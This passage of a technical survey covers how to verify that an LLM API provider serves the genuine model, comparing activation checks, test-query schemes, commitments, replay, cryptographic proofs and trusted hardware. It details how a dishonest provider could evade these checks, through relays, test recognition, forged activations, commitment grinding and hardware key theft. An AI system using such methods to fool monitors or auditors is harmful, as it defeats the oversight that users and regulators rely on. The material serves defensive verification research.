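SVIP is the easiest check to evade this way, because it measures only how the model read the prompt. The provider can have the genuine model read the prompt, send the correct result to the customer and let another model write the answer. SVIP's secret doesn't prevent this, because it stops a provider from inventing activations, and these come from the genuine model.

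TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR also cover the answer, but a provider could have a cheap model write it and then run the finished text through the genuine model to get the activations. The verifier's replay would process the same text with the same weights, so the activations would match apart from rounding. If the provider can also replay text three to five times as fast as it generates it, this would add between a fifth and a third of the genuine model's usual cost to every answer, which still leaves room for a profit. This attack is deduced from how the checks work and has not been demonstrated. Token-DiFR would prevent it because the tokens have to be those the genuine model would choose with the customer's seed.

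### How many checks it takes

Suppose a provider substitutes another model for a random 10% of requests and can't recognise checks. Suppose also that a check always identifies the substitute when it meets it. The chance that n checks all reach the genuine model is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of catching the provider is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The probability of catching the provider is 94.8% with 28 checks and 95.3% with 29. When the provider substitutes a smaller share of requests, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by that share, by the same arithmetic as the rule for zero errors. If it substitutes 1% of requests, 299 checks are needed.

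Now suppose the provider recognises a fraction r of the checks and answers those with the genuine model. If it substitutes a fraction ε of all other requests, the chance that one check exposes it is

p = (1 − r)ε.

| Checks the provider recognises | Chance that one check exposes it (ε = 10%) | Checks needed for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 29 |
| 50% | 5% | 59 |
| 90% | 1% | 299 |
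| 99% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| All | 0 | No number is enough |

These figures are for checks that never wrongly reject the genuine model. At a false-reject rate of 1%, an honest provider would fail at least one of 29 checks about 25% of the time.

They also assume that the provider decides independently for each request whether to use the substitute. A provider could instead always give the substitute to the same 10% of its customers. A verifier with a single account would have a 90% chance of never reaching the substitute, however many queries it sent. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that hosted services can differ by user, region and account type even when the provider is honest. The 29 checks therefore need to come from different accounts and places.

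### What the audit of commercial APIs found

Random substitution is much harder to detect when a single check can't identify the substitute with certainty. Cai and colleagues used Model Equality Testing on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, mixing each model's answers with those of an 8-bit copy. When the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it was set to flag an honest provider.

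Benchmark scores were hardly more useful. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. A provider that used the copy for a fifth of the questions would score about 78.10%, and few auditors could repeat the test enough times to detect the difference. An auditor could also mistake the effect of an undisclosed temperature setting for that of a weaker model.

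Looking for exact matches had the opposite problem, because it would have flagged every provider. Cai and colleagues had two smaller models always choose the most likely token, sent 100 prompts to several providers, and compared the answers with those from their own copies. They never got an exact match.

They consider logprobs the strongest evidence available from software alone, but a provider can defeat a logprob check by withholding logprobs or by returning genuine ones only to suspected auditors. They conclude that users have no reliable software-only method for catching a determined provider. Their experiments support this for quantisation and random substitution, but for relays they only argue it, and they did not measure how well a provider could recognise tests.

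### Tests that have to look ordinary

Research on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, has looked more closely at whether a provider can recognize the test. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) assumes a dishonest provider and requires test images that the provider can't distinguish from normal ones, so it has to answer them with the model that is actually in service.

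PublicCheck's images lie near a decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another, so even a small change to the model is likely to change the label. The method makes them by encoding real pictures with a generative model, slightly altering features such as texture or colour, and decoding the result. Each user gets new test images, so the provider can't answer with correct labels saved from an earlier check. Wang and colleagues tested the method on three backdoor attacks and several compressed models. Five images were enough to detect every modified model, whereas ordinary images chosen at random detected only 10% to 20% of the backdoored ones.

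They report that the images look smooth and show few visible artefacts. The method needs a stronger property, since a provider has the whole model and can examine how each image affects it, as well as what a person would see.

### Why sensitive tests give themselves away

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, prove that any test input which reacts unusually strongly to tampering is to some extent recognisable. Let s(x) be the probability that input x gets a different label when someone modifies the model, with the modification drawn at random from some chosen set. If F is the distribution of test inputs and G that of ordinary ones, the excess sensitivity of the tests is

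Δ = E_F[s(x)] − E_G[s(x)],

where E is the average over each distribution. The theorem states that

TV(F, G) ≥ |Δ| and BA ≥ (1 + |Δ|)/2.

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that F and G assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. BA, the balanced accuracy of the best possible classifier, is the average of its success rates on test inputs and on ordinary ones, so guessing gives 50%.

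The proof takes two lines:

1. Any function h with values between 0 and 1 satisfies |E_F[h] − E_G[h]| ≤ TV(F, G), and since s is a probability, choosing h = s gives |Δ| ≤ TV(F, G).
2. The best classifier has a balanced accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, which is therefore at least (1 + |Δ|)/2.

For example, suppose tampering changes the label of 50% of test inputs and 10% of ordinary ones, so Δ is 0.4. Someone who guessed "test" whenever the label changed would correctly identify 50% of the tests and 90% of the ordinary inputs. Their average accuracy would be 70%, which is the theorem's minimum.

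The theorem holds whatever the inputs are. For a language model, s(x) could be the chance that the answer to prompt x raises an alarm after tampering. Keeping the individual tests secret doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem concerns what the tests have in common.

### What recognition costs the verifier

Hoque and colleagues tested PublicCheck and four other frameworks for generating test images. They used three classifier architectures and three datasets, one of them of traffic signs. For each of the nine combinations, they made 30 modified models (270 in all) by fine-tuning the last layer, causing the model to mislabel one chosen image, planting backdoors, flipping bits, quantising and pruning. They assumed the provider keeps the original model, knows which framework the verifier uses and sees every query. The provider returns only a label for each image.

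The theorem's minimum, calculated from the measured excess sensitivity, was a balanced accuracy of only 52.9% to 71.1%, depending on the framework, but detectors that Hoque and colleagues trained for each framework reached 95.6% to 100%. SSF was among the easiest frameworks to recognise, even though it had the smallest excess sensitivity. Much of the detectors' accuracy must therefore come from side effects of how the frameworks create images, as the researchers acknowledge. Better generation might remove those side effects, but it couldn't push the achievable detection accuracy below the theorem's minimum without also reducing sensitivity.

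A provider loses little when its detector mistakes ordinary queries for tests. The detector for the MiSentry framework wrongly flagged 4.8% of ordinary images, the highest rate of the five detectors. A provider using it would run the genuine model for about one ordinary query in 20 and keep most of its savings.

The table shows what happens when the provider uses the original model to answer the tests it recognises. The last column gives the number of queries the verifier needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed labels.

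| Test images | Labels changed by tampering | Images recognised | Changed labels the verifier sees | Queries for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.36% | 100.00% | at most 0.0022% | at least 708,000 |
| SSF | 12.99% | 99.78% | 0.0104% | 151,400 |
| IBSF | 45.76% | 99.89% | 0.0163% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.35% | 98.11% | 0.3844% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.80% | 96.07% | 0.6059% | 2,589 |
| Ordinary images | 7.10% | 1.20% | 7.01% | 221 |

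SDBF would need about 20 queries on average to find ten changed labels if the provider didn't recognise tests, compared with about 141 for ordinary images. When the provider does recognise them, all five frameworks need more queries than ordinary images would. The few test images that go undetected are also less useful than average, because the detectors tend to catch the most sensitive ones.

The figure of 708,000 is less certain than it looks. The verifier saw no changed labels with SDBF, so Hoque and colleagues calculated an upper limit from 135,000 pairs of images and modified models, but those pairs came from only 4,500 images, each reused with 30 models. If each image counts as one trial, up to 0.067% of the images could escape recognition, and the minimum number of queries falls to a few tens of thousands. That is still more than 100 times the number of ordinary images required.

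All these numbers come from image classifiers that return only labels. A language model receives more varied queries and returns much more information, so the recognition rates and query counts don't carry over directly. Hoque and colleagues mention RESF as an extension of the same idea to language models but did not test it.

### When the provider prepares for the wrong test

The provider is worse at recognising the verifier's images if it doesn't know which framework produced them. In the most extreme case, it used a detector built for MiSentry against PublicCheck's images and recognised only 24.92% of them. The verifier then needed 66 queries to find ten changed labels, compared with 221 using ordinary images.

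Hoque and colleagues describe such cases as a small subset of their results, but the advantage may extend a little further. A provider that had prepared for the other four frameworks recognised 54.4% of PublicCheck's images. If recognition and sensitivity were unrelated, a verifier would see a changed label in about 13% of queries, nearly twice the rate for ordinary images. MiSentry's rate would be about the same as for ordinary images. The other three frameworks gained almost nothing from being unfamiliar, since the provider still recognised at least 98% of their images.

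An unpublished method can therefore help until the provider learns about it or prepares for something similar. But an audit that depends on a secret method is hard for outsiders to assess, and the provider can reasonably object to an accusation it cannot examine.

### The failed compromise

Hoque and colleagues also tried to make the tests harder to recognize. MiSentry already keeps the classifier's uncertainty about its images within a normal range, so they narrowed that range for one combination of model and dataset. Recognition fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, but the share of labels changed by tampering also fell, from 26.8% to 17.6%. The verifier still benefits overall. If recognition and sensitivity are independent, the chance that a query both escapes recognition and reveals tampering rises from about 1.3% to 4.9%, though this remains below the 7.0% average for ordinary images across all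 the combinations.

They then designed a new framework, MAZE, which also requires the classifier's internal representation of a test image to resemble those of ordinary images. The provider recognised 60.5% of MAZE's images, a far smaller share than for the other five frameworks. But 26.2% of MAZE's images were unaltered originals, because it had failed to find a suitable change. The provider recognised 76.4% of the rest. Tampering changed the labels of only 7.19% of the successfully altered images, almost the same rate as for ordinary images, so MAZE's images had lost most of their advantage in detecting tampering.

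Ordinary images would be a better choice than MAZE once the provider's filtering is taken into account. MAZE's reported figure of 216 queries for ten changed labels, which looks about as good as that for ordinary images, leaves out this filtering. With 76.4% of the altered images recognised, the verifier would need roughly 900 queries, again assuming that recognition is unrelated to sensitivity.

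### Using ordinary traffic as the test

If the provider can recognize special test queries, the verifier can instead send queries that real customers might send. The provider then cannot reliably tell which queries are tests, so it must either run the genuine model for a large share of its customers or risk detection.

The main drawback is that ordinary inputs rarely reveal some changes to the model. The 221 queries in the table are based on an average over six kinds of modification. Quantisation changed the labels of 21.09% of ordinary images, so finding ten changed labels would take about 47 queries on average. Fine-tuning the last layer changed only 0.24%, which raises the average to about 4,200 queries. The same fine-tuning changed the labels of SDBF's images 21.36% of the time, so a verifier who uses ordinary images instead of special tests loses the most sensitivity to changes like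 this one. Ordinary traffic is also unlikely to contain the trigger for a backdoor.

An auditor also has to send queries the way an ordinary customer would. Hoque and colleagues' detectors did not use the timing of queries or the history of accounts, but a real provider could. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend that auditors vary their locations, network addresses, accounts and patterns of use. This is expensive for a small auditor, and a provider could make it even harder by checking customers' identities.

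### Secret and rotated queries

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the tests into a public set, which lets anyone repeat the check, and a private set, which the verifier keeps secret and replaces over time. If a provider has adapted its service to the public tests, the public results will stay the same while the private ones change, which reveals the adaptation.

This works against a provider that has prepared for particular questions. It fails if the provider can recognise the private tests by their style or origin, because the genuine model will then answer both sets. A private test also stops being secret once the verifier sends it, since the provider can keep a copy, so the verifier needs a steady supply of new tests that don't resemble the old ones too closely.

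Developers who use fingerprints to prove they own a model face a similar problem. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a malicious host could make 65% to 100% of the verification queries fail in ten fingerprinting schemes.

### Checking answers that users already have

The verifier can also choose what to check after the provider has answered. Users keep their prompts and answers, and the verifier later replays a random sample on a trusted copy of the model. The provider can't know which answers will be checked when it chooses which model to run, so it can't reserve the genuine model for those answers. If 10% of the stored answers came from a substitute, a random sample of 29 would include at least one of them with 95% probability.

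The check still has to identify that answer as the substitute's. Token-DiFR can work on stored text if the user also set and recorded the seed, but many answers are shorter than the 1,000 or so tokens it may need. If the provider substitutes only occasionally, combining several answers would mix genuine tokens with the substitute's and weaken the evidence.

Provider-supplied activations are much less useful against a provider that keeps the genuine model. If the verifier requests them only after choosing an answer to check, the provider can run that one text through the genuine model and send the result. Requiring the provider to commit to the activations when it gives the answer would prevent this, but it could still have a cheaper model write the text and then compute the activations with the genuine one.

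Replay also requires the weights, so ordinary users can apply it only to open models. For a closed model, the developer would have to do the replay or give a trusted auditor a copy of the weights. Users must be willing to share their conversations, and the verifier needs to know about any hidden system prompt. A stored conversation is weak evidence in a dispute unless someone can prove that the provider sent that answer.

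### How to word the result

PublicCheck counts a model as intact if every test image gets the expected label. This claims too much, even if the images are as sensitive as Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues report. Correct labels show only that whatever answered those queries behaved like the genuine model on them, and a provider that relayed the queries to the genuine model would return the same labels.

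In more recent and more careful work, Ristea and Mavroudis say that behavioural tests can detect unintended changes but can't supply "proof of identity" when a provider identifies the tests and adapts to them. A research group could use such tests to check whether a model has changed since an earlier experiment. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation by trusted hardware for regulatory decisions, where a provider may have a reason to conceal changes.

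In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for coding agents, which are language models that edit and test software through a program called a harness. Their method, LIDAR, gives the agent six small programming tasks, including one in which a test contradicts the user's instructions, and records how the agent handles them. It then compares this behaviour with references for known models and returns a verdict of "supports claim", "contradicts claim" or "unknown". Wang and colleagues call these verdicts "behavioral evidence, not remote attestation".

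LIDAR identified known models less reliably when it could also return an "unknown" verdict. When it only had to choose among 24 models with references, including GPT-6 Astra, it was right 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. When samples could also come from models without references, it correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of the samples from known models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those from unknown ones. Only four models served as unknowns in that final test.

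Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested LIDAR against a provider that tells the model to hide its identity or reformats its final answers. Accuracy fell by at most about six percentage points among six models. They say this doesn't show that LIDAR resists deliberate imitation or a provider that sends audit tasks to a different model. The evidence for LIDAR therefore covers levels 1 and 2.

A "supports claim" verdict can raise the probability that a provider is honest without lowering the probability that it runs a relay. Suppose a verifier believes before any check that there is a 90% chance that a provider is honest, an 8% chance that it uses a crude substitute and a 2% chance that it runs a relay that recognises every test. The check catches 99% of crude substitutes and never rejects the genuine model. After a pass, the chance of a crude substitute falls to about 0.1% and the chance of honest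 service rises to 97.7%. The chance of a relay also rises slightly, to 2.2%, and further passes of the same kind will not lower it.

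## Binding the measurement to the answers users receive

A relay succeeds because nothing links the computation the verifier measures to the answer a user receives. Creating that link requires showing that the enrolled weights produced a particular user's answer from that user's prompt.

Researchers have tried four ways to tie the measurement to the answers users receive. The provider can commit to the model's internal values before it knows which ones the verifier will check. A trusted party can re-run recorded traffic. The provider can produce a cryptographic proof of the computation. Trusted hardware can attest to the computation. All four require changes to the serving system, though most don't change the weights.

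### Commitments and random opening

A commitment lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. A provider can commit to a number by publishing its hash (usually with random digits added before hashing, so that nobody can find the number by trying likely ones). The provider can't later claim a different number, because the hash wouldn't match.

For a long list of values, the provider can use a Merkle tree. It hashes each value, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. With four values a, b, c and d, the root is

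H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d))).

To open c, the provider reveals c, H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)), and the verifier recomputes the root from these. Opening one value out of a million takes only 20 extra hashes.

The first toy model shows how this can expose a false answer. On the sentence about France, its activations were (1, 1), and its logits were 3 for "Paris", 1 for "London" and 0 for "Rome". Suppose the provider answers "Rome" and commits to a false logit of 5 for it. The verifier then picks one of the three logits at random. If it picks "Rome", it asks for the two activations, applies the genuine weights (1, −1) and gets 0 instead of 5. If it picks another logit, the values match, so one check catches the provider a third of the time.

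The provider could also commit to false activations of (1, −4), which give logits of −2, 1 and 5. The last layer's arithmetic is then correct, but the genuine first layer turns the input (1, 2) into a second activation of 1, not −4. Since the prompt fixes the input and the user has the answer, a false answer always leaves an error somewhere between the two, which the verifier finds only by opening the values where it occurs.

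The provider must commit to its values before it learns which ones the verifier will open. Otherwise, it could get those values right and invent the rest. Some protocols save a message by deriving the random choice of values from the commitment. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, show that a provider can then try one false commitment after another until the choice misses the errors. Each try took 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2. With the small sample they used for a 70-billion-parameter model, a provider hiding one error would need 1.02 tries on average. The random choice should therefore come from the verifier or a public source of randomness, after the provider has registered exactly one commitment for the request.

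Having the provider commit before the auditor asks for a proof also helps the auditor pass as an ordinary customer. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider returns a commitment to its logits with every answer. The auditor sends a normal query, waits for the answer, and only then reveals who it is and demands a proof. The provider can still try to recognise audit queries in advance, unless the auditor checks real customers' stored answers instead.

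### Checking a path through the network

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) apply random opening to a whole network. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights after training, and the provider commits to all the activations for each request. The verifier picks a random output and recomputes it from the activations in the layer before. It then picks one of those activations and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Checking a single random activation would work badly, because two models' activations tend to differ mostly in the late layers.

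The protocol is fast. For Llama 2 7B on a consumer GPU, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verifying took 12.44 milliseconds, with about 3.4 megabytes of data to send. The verifier needs no copy of the model, because the provider sends the relevant weights and shows that they belong to the published commitment. Every check therefore reveals some of the weights, which a developer of a closed model may not accept. The check is still observational because it doesn't alter the weights, but the serving software has to record and hash the activations.

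The protection this check gives depends on how the provider cheats. If the provider runs another model and honestly commits to that model's activations, the check works if models that give clearly different answers also have clearly different activations, and a random path is likely to reveal the difference. Anchuri and colleagues tested this by comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 25 texts. The average discrepancy rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. Whether a verifier can rely on such discrepancies depends on how they compare with rounding differences between machines running the same model. A quantised copy would probably be harder to detect than the chat version.

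They also used the genuine model's weights to try to forge activations that would pass for its own. Across about 3.5 million paths, the discrepancy never fell below 0.373. There were far fewer independent attempts, since the experiment used 22 prompts with 30 attempts each. A better method might also succeed.

The guarantee is weak against a provider who can commit to anything. If the provider falsifies one value in a layer of N values, a random path misses it with probability at least 1 − 1/N. The main layers of Llama 2 7B have 4,096 values, so a verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the error. If the openings didn't overlap, the provider would have to send about 40 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the model. Anchuri and colleagues leave this case open for language models. They argue that a low chance of detection can still deter a provider who serves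 many requests and faces a severe penalty, which is reasonable for a company that could lose customers.

### Committing from the genuine model while serving another

Even if a provider must commit in advance, it can have a cheaper model write the text, run the genuine model over that text, and commit to the resulting activations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) therefore describes checks that only compare activations as "proofs of reconstructability", not proofs of which model wrote the text.

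*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) relies on cost to discourage this. The provider passes one layer's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites them as a long list of features, most of which are zero. The provider then commits to the 32 largest features for each token before the verifier chooses which tokens to open. These steps added 18.5% to the computing time for a single request but at most 2.1% for a batch of 32. All 17 substitutes and imitations that Liu tested failed the check when they committed to their own features. The same attackers passed an SVIP-style check that required no advance commitment by relaying the verifier's request to the genuine model.

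The commitment closes that gap only if running the genuine model alongside the substitute isn't worthwhile. Liu found that doing both took 97% as long as honest service, so a provider would gain little by cheating. But this figure comes from one system and doesn't account for parallel hardware. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that finished text can be processed 3 to 10 times as fast as it is generated. If a provider could reach that speed, cheating could still be worthwhile. Liu suggests adding trusted hardware for a stronger link.

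### Binding the choice of words

A commitment can close this gap without trusted hardware if it also covers how the provider chose each token. *CommitLLM*, a protocol for open-weight models, does this. CCSD, a cryptography centre at the University of Buenos Aires, announced it in April as joint work with the software company LambdaClass (CCSD, 2026).

The provider runs the model normally and returns a receipt with each answer. The receipt commits the provider to the prompt, the internal values, the sampling settings and the random numbers used to choose tokens. If the verifier audits the answer, the provider reveals the committed data for the requested tokens and layers, and the verifier replays the choice of each token. Text from a cheaper model would fail unless the genuine model would pick the same tokens with the same random numbers. The customer should supply the random seed, as in Token-DiFR,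 so that the provider cannot choose numbers to fit the text.

CommitLLM also avoids the weakness of following a single path, because it checks all of a layer's matrix multiplication at once with a method called Freivalds' check. In the toy model, the first layer has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and turns x = (1, 2) into h = (1, 1). Before any audit, the verifier picks a secret vector v = (3, 5) and combines the rows in these proportions, which gives

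3·(1, 0) + 5·(−1, 1) = (−2, 5).

To check h, the verifier compares two short products:

(−2, 5)·(1, 2) = 8 and (3, 5)·(1, 1) = 8.

The false activations (1, −4) give 3 − 20 = −17, so they fail. False activations of (6, −2) would pass, since 18 − 10 is also 8, but the provider can't find them without knowing v. If each entry of v can take more than a billion values, any particular false result has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the check takes 8,192 multiplications, while recomputing the activations would take almost 17 million.

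The supported models use 8-bit whole numbers in these multiplications, so the sums are exact. Attention still runs in floating point, so the verifier has to accept small differences there. In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, more than 99.8% of the values were within one rounding step of the replay, and the largest difference was nine steps. The verifier checks only a sample of the stored results for earlier tokens unless it requests an audit that takes more computation.

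According to CCSD, recording the internal values slows generation by 12% to 14%. This figure excludes the time the provider needs to build the commitments, which the current prototype finishes before it continues. A routine audit of Llama 3.1 70B, which opens ten layers, takes an ordinary processor 1.3 milliseconds per token, while a full audit takes about 10 milliseconds per token. LambdaClass describes the software as under active development, and the formal proofs are unfinished. The verifier must keep v secret and needs the weights to prepare it, so CommitLLM currently suits open models.

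Commitments can require little extra computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead of 0.97% of a single forward pass for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier. These protocols differ much more in which forms of cheating an opened commitment would reveal.

### Re-running recorded traffic

A trusted party with the weights can check an answer directly by running the model again. Rinberg and colleagues designed such a system to catch an intruder who controls a company's inference server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. A separate server logs every prompt, answer and random seed, along with the versions of the model and code. An isolated verification server then re-runs the model on a random sample of the logged prompts.

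The verification server estimates how likely an honest run with the recorded seed would be to pick each token, allowing for rounding errors. Token-DiFR is one of its two methods. A substitute model would raise alarms for the same reason that hidden data does, because it picks tokens that the genuine model would not. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut an intruder's capacity to hide information to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. The false-positive rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%) while the main text gives 10⁻² percent (0.01%).

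At the speeds that Rinberg and colleagues give, re-running 1% of the traffic to check it would take between 0.1% and 0.33% of the computing power used to generate all the traffic. The method is fully observational, since the company only has to add a log and does not change the model.

The log connects the measurement to what users receive, because every answer must pass through it to leave the data centre. But the system depends on a complete and unalterable log, a trustworthy verification server, and a sample that nobody can predict or influence. These conditions can hold when a company is defending itself against an intruder, but they fail at level 4 if the company itself is dishonest, since it would control the log, the sample and the verification server.

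Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes having an outsider take over the recording. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and its proposal is meant for an agreement between rival states. Inspectors would install network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic on the data centre's cables. The taps would send the verifier only signed hashes, and the provider would keep the traffic. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the provider would have to enter the matching records into a sealed environment with no network connection. Machines there would re-run the computation and release only what both sides had agreed to disclose. The provider's weights and its customers' data would never leave the site.

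Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because several simple devices from different supply chains would compute each hash and the two sides would compare the results. The design relies instead on physical security, with guards, cabling inspections and monitoring for computers that bypass the taps. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built it yet. A mismatch would need careful investigation, because a hardware fault can look the same as cheating.

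A tap records what the servers send out, but the provider could still change an answer before it reaches the user. Users could detect this if they received a proof that their answer was in the committed record.

Anchuri and colleagues describe a method that takes less computation, for a client who can query two providers, at least one of which is honest. If the providers disagree, the client compares their commitments halfway through the computation, then halfway through the part where the disagreement starts, and so on. For the 192 intermediate results recorded for Llama 2 7B, about eight comparisons are enough to find the first disputed step, which is the only one the client needs to check. The two providers would need to use identical arithmetic, or rounding differences alone could make honest providers disagree.

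### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that the committed weights turn a given prompt into a given answer. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. zkLLM, mentioned earlier for its slow proofs, works this way. A provider can't benefit from recognising the check, because it has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for an answer the committed weights don't produce. The verifier must still trust the cryptographic assumptions, the translation of the model into equations and whoever published the commitment to the weights. As Lim and Yong point out, a commitment identifies particular weights but doesn't show that they belong to the model the provider advertises.

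These proofs are slow because they add computationally demanding cryptographic operations to every elementary step of the computation. The table compares measurements by Anchuri and colleagues on a consumer GPU with those by Lim and Yong, who ran their proofs on large servers without GPUs. The size of zkLLM's proof comes from its developers. Lim and Yong divide the model into chunks, commit to the values at every boundary, and prove either a sample of the chunks or all of them.

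| Method | Model | Part checked | Provider's time | Verifier's time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | one path | 5.8 ms to commit | 12.44 ms | 3.4 MB |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | everything | 388.3 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama 1.1B | 7 of 47 chunks | 276.8 s | 1.7 s | 1.8 MB |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama 1.1B | all 47 chunks | 1,256.1 s | 17.7 s | 26 MB |
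| Lim and Yong | Llama 2 70B | 5 of 163 chunks | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | 4.3 MB |

The TinyLlama figures are for a maximum of eight tokens, including the prompt. The 1,259 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model exclude the time spent running the model, which was 97.4% of the total request time. These figures imply that the full request took about 13 hours for a very short text, mostly because the software did its whole-number arithmetic on a single processor thread.

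Proving only a sample saves time but weakens the guarantee. The protocol always proves the two chunks that contain the prompt and the answer, then picks s of the remaining M chunks at random. If b of those M are false, the chance of missing all of them is

C(M − b, s)/C(M, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the 70-billion-parameter run, M was 161 and s was 3, so a single false chunk had a 3/161 chance of being in the sample, or 1.9%. A provider who cheated in this way on every request would have an even chance of getting caught after 37 independent audits, and a 95% chance after 160.

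Lim and Yong also put several requests into one proof, because the time needed depends mainly on the number of weights. Twelve short requests to TinyLlama took 181.9 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one. But the twelve requests share one random sample, so they count as a single audit.

The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they may reveal information about the weights. They also use cryptographic test parameters, and whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs. A real service would need parameters from a procedure that prevents this.

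Lim and Yong's system can't prove ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it first converts the model to whole numbers. An early converted version of TinyLlama produced nonsense. After a repair, the converted model's most likely token matched the original's at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a standard text collection. The proof itself adds nothing to the network, but a service that needs this conversion has to run the converted model instead of the original. A regulator who had tested the original would therefore receive proofs about a noticeably different model, and would have to evaluate that one as well.

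### Attestation by trusted hardware

Trusted hardware avoids most of this cost by having a chip vouch for the software that runs on it. The link from the chip to the user's answer has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result.
3. That software hashes the model's weights and starts the service only if the hash matches a published value.
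4. The software creates a new key in protected memory, has the chip vouch for it and uses it to sign each answer together with its prompt.

If the model runs on a GPU, the GPU needs its own key and attestation, and it must exchange only encrypted data with the processor. Nvidia calls this confidential computing and has offered it since the H100, a data-centre GPU.

Tinfoil (2026), which sells access to models running on such hardware, describes a product, Modelwrap, that works similarly. It publishes a commitment to the weights, binds the server to that commitment and lets the customer's software check it on every request. Tinfoil says it has seen no other provider offer such a guarantee, though it has an interest in saying so.

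Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, since it mainly adds hashing the weights at loading, encrypting data and signing answers. It also leaves the weights unaltered, but it identifies the files and software that the machine loaded and doesn't measure the network. Users have to trust the manufacturer, and someone has to inspect the attested software, because a program that sends half its requests to another model can still have a valid attestation.

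Users also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine, which in this case is the provider. Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 show that a provider could break the hardware's protections with little equipment. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket. Battering RAM, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, used a board costing about $50 to bypass the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors with DDR4 memory. WireTap, by Seto and colleagues, recovered an Intel chip's attestation key, also on DDR4, with equipment costing less than $1,000. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended this to newer servers with DDR5 memory for a similar price, and used the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, so that work on an unprotected GPU could appear protected.

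An outside hacker would find it hard to get the physical access these attacks need, and TEE.fail also requires administrator control of the machine. A provider that owns its servers has both. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. A stolen key is especially damaging because it can be used to sign attestations for machines that have no protection, until the manufacturer finds out and revokes it. Attestation therefore covers level 4 as long as the provider doesn't tamper with the hardware, but it doesn't cover level 5. Moving from level 4 to level 5 now costs less than many laptops, though guards or inspections of the kind Cankaya proposes would make it harder.

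### What internal measurement still adds

Even when one of these methods ties the answer to the genuine weights, measuring activations can still catch errors that happen after the weights have loaded. An attestation remains valid if a faulty GPU or a badly written kernel then computes the wrong numbers. TrustSeed's experiments showed that a single flipped bit in memory can ruin a model. A comparison with reference activations could reveal such a fault, and so could re-execution, which Rinberg and colleagues also recommend for finding bugs.

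Measurement also helps if trust in the hardware turns out to be misplaced. A provider with a stolen attestation key can sign any statement about what it has loaded. But if the provider must also commit to activations for every answer, and the verifier later checks a random sample of them by replay, the provider has to run the genuine model over each text or risk detection. This removes some of the profit from cheating, and adding a check on the choice of tokens, with a seed from the customer, would remove most of the rest. Cankaya suggests activation hashes for a related purpose, to distinguish two slightly different computations that produce the same text.

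Some developers won't give a verifier the weights, which rules out replay on the verifier's own machines. During enrolment, such a developer could run the genuine model on a set of prompts under supervision and give the verifier a few numbers computed from the activations for each prompt. Attested software could later report the same numbers from the running service. The verifier would need to keep the prompts secret and use each only once, and the developer would want to release as few numbers as possible to avoid leaking the weights.
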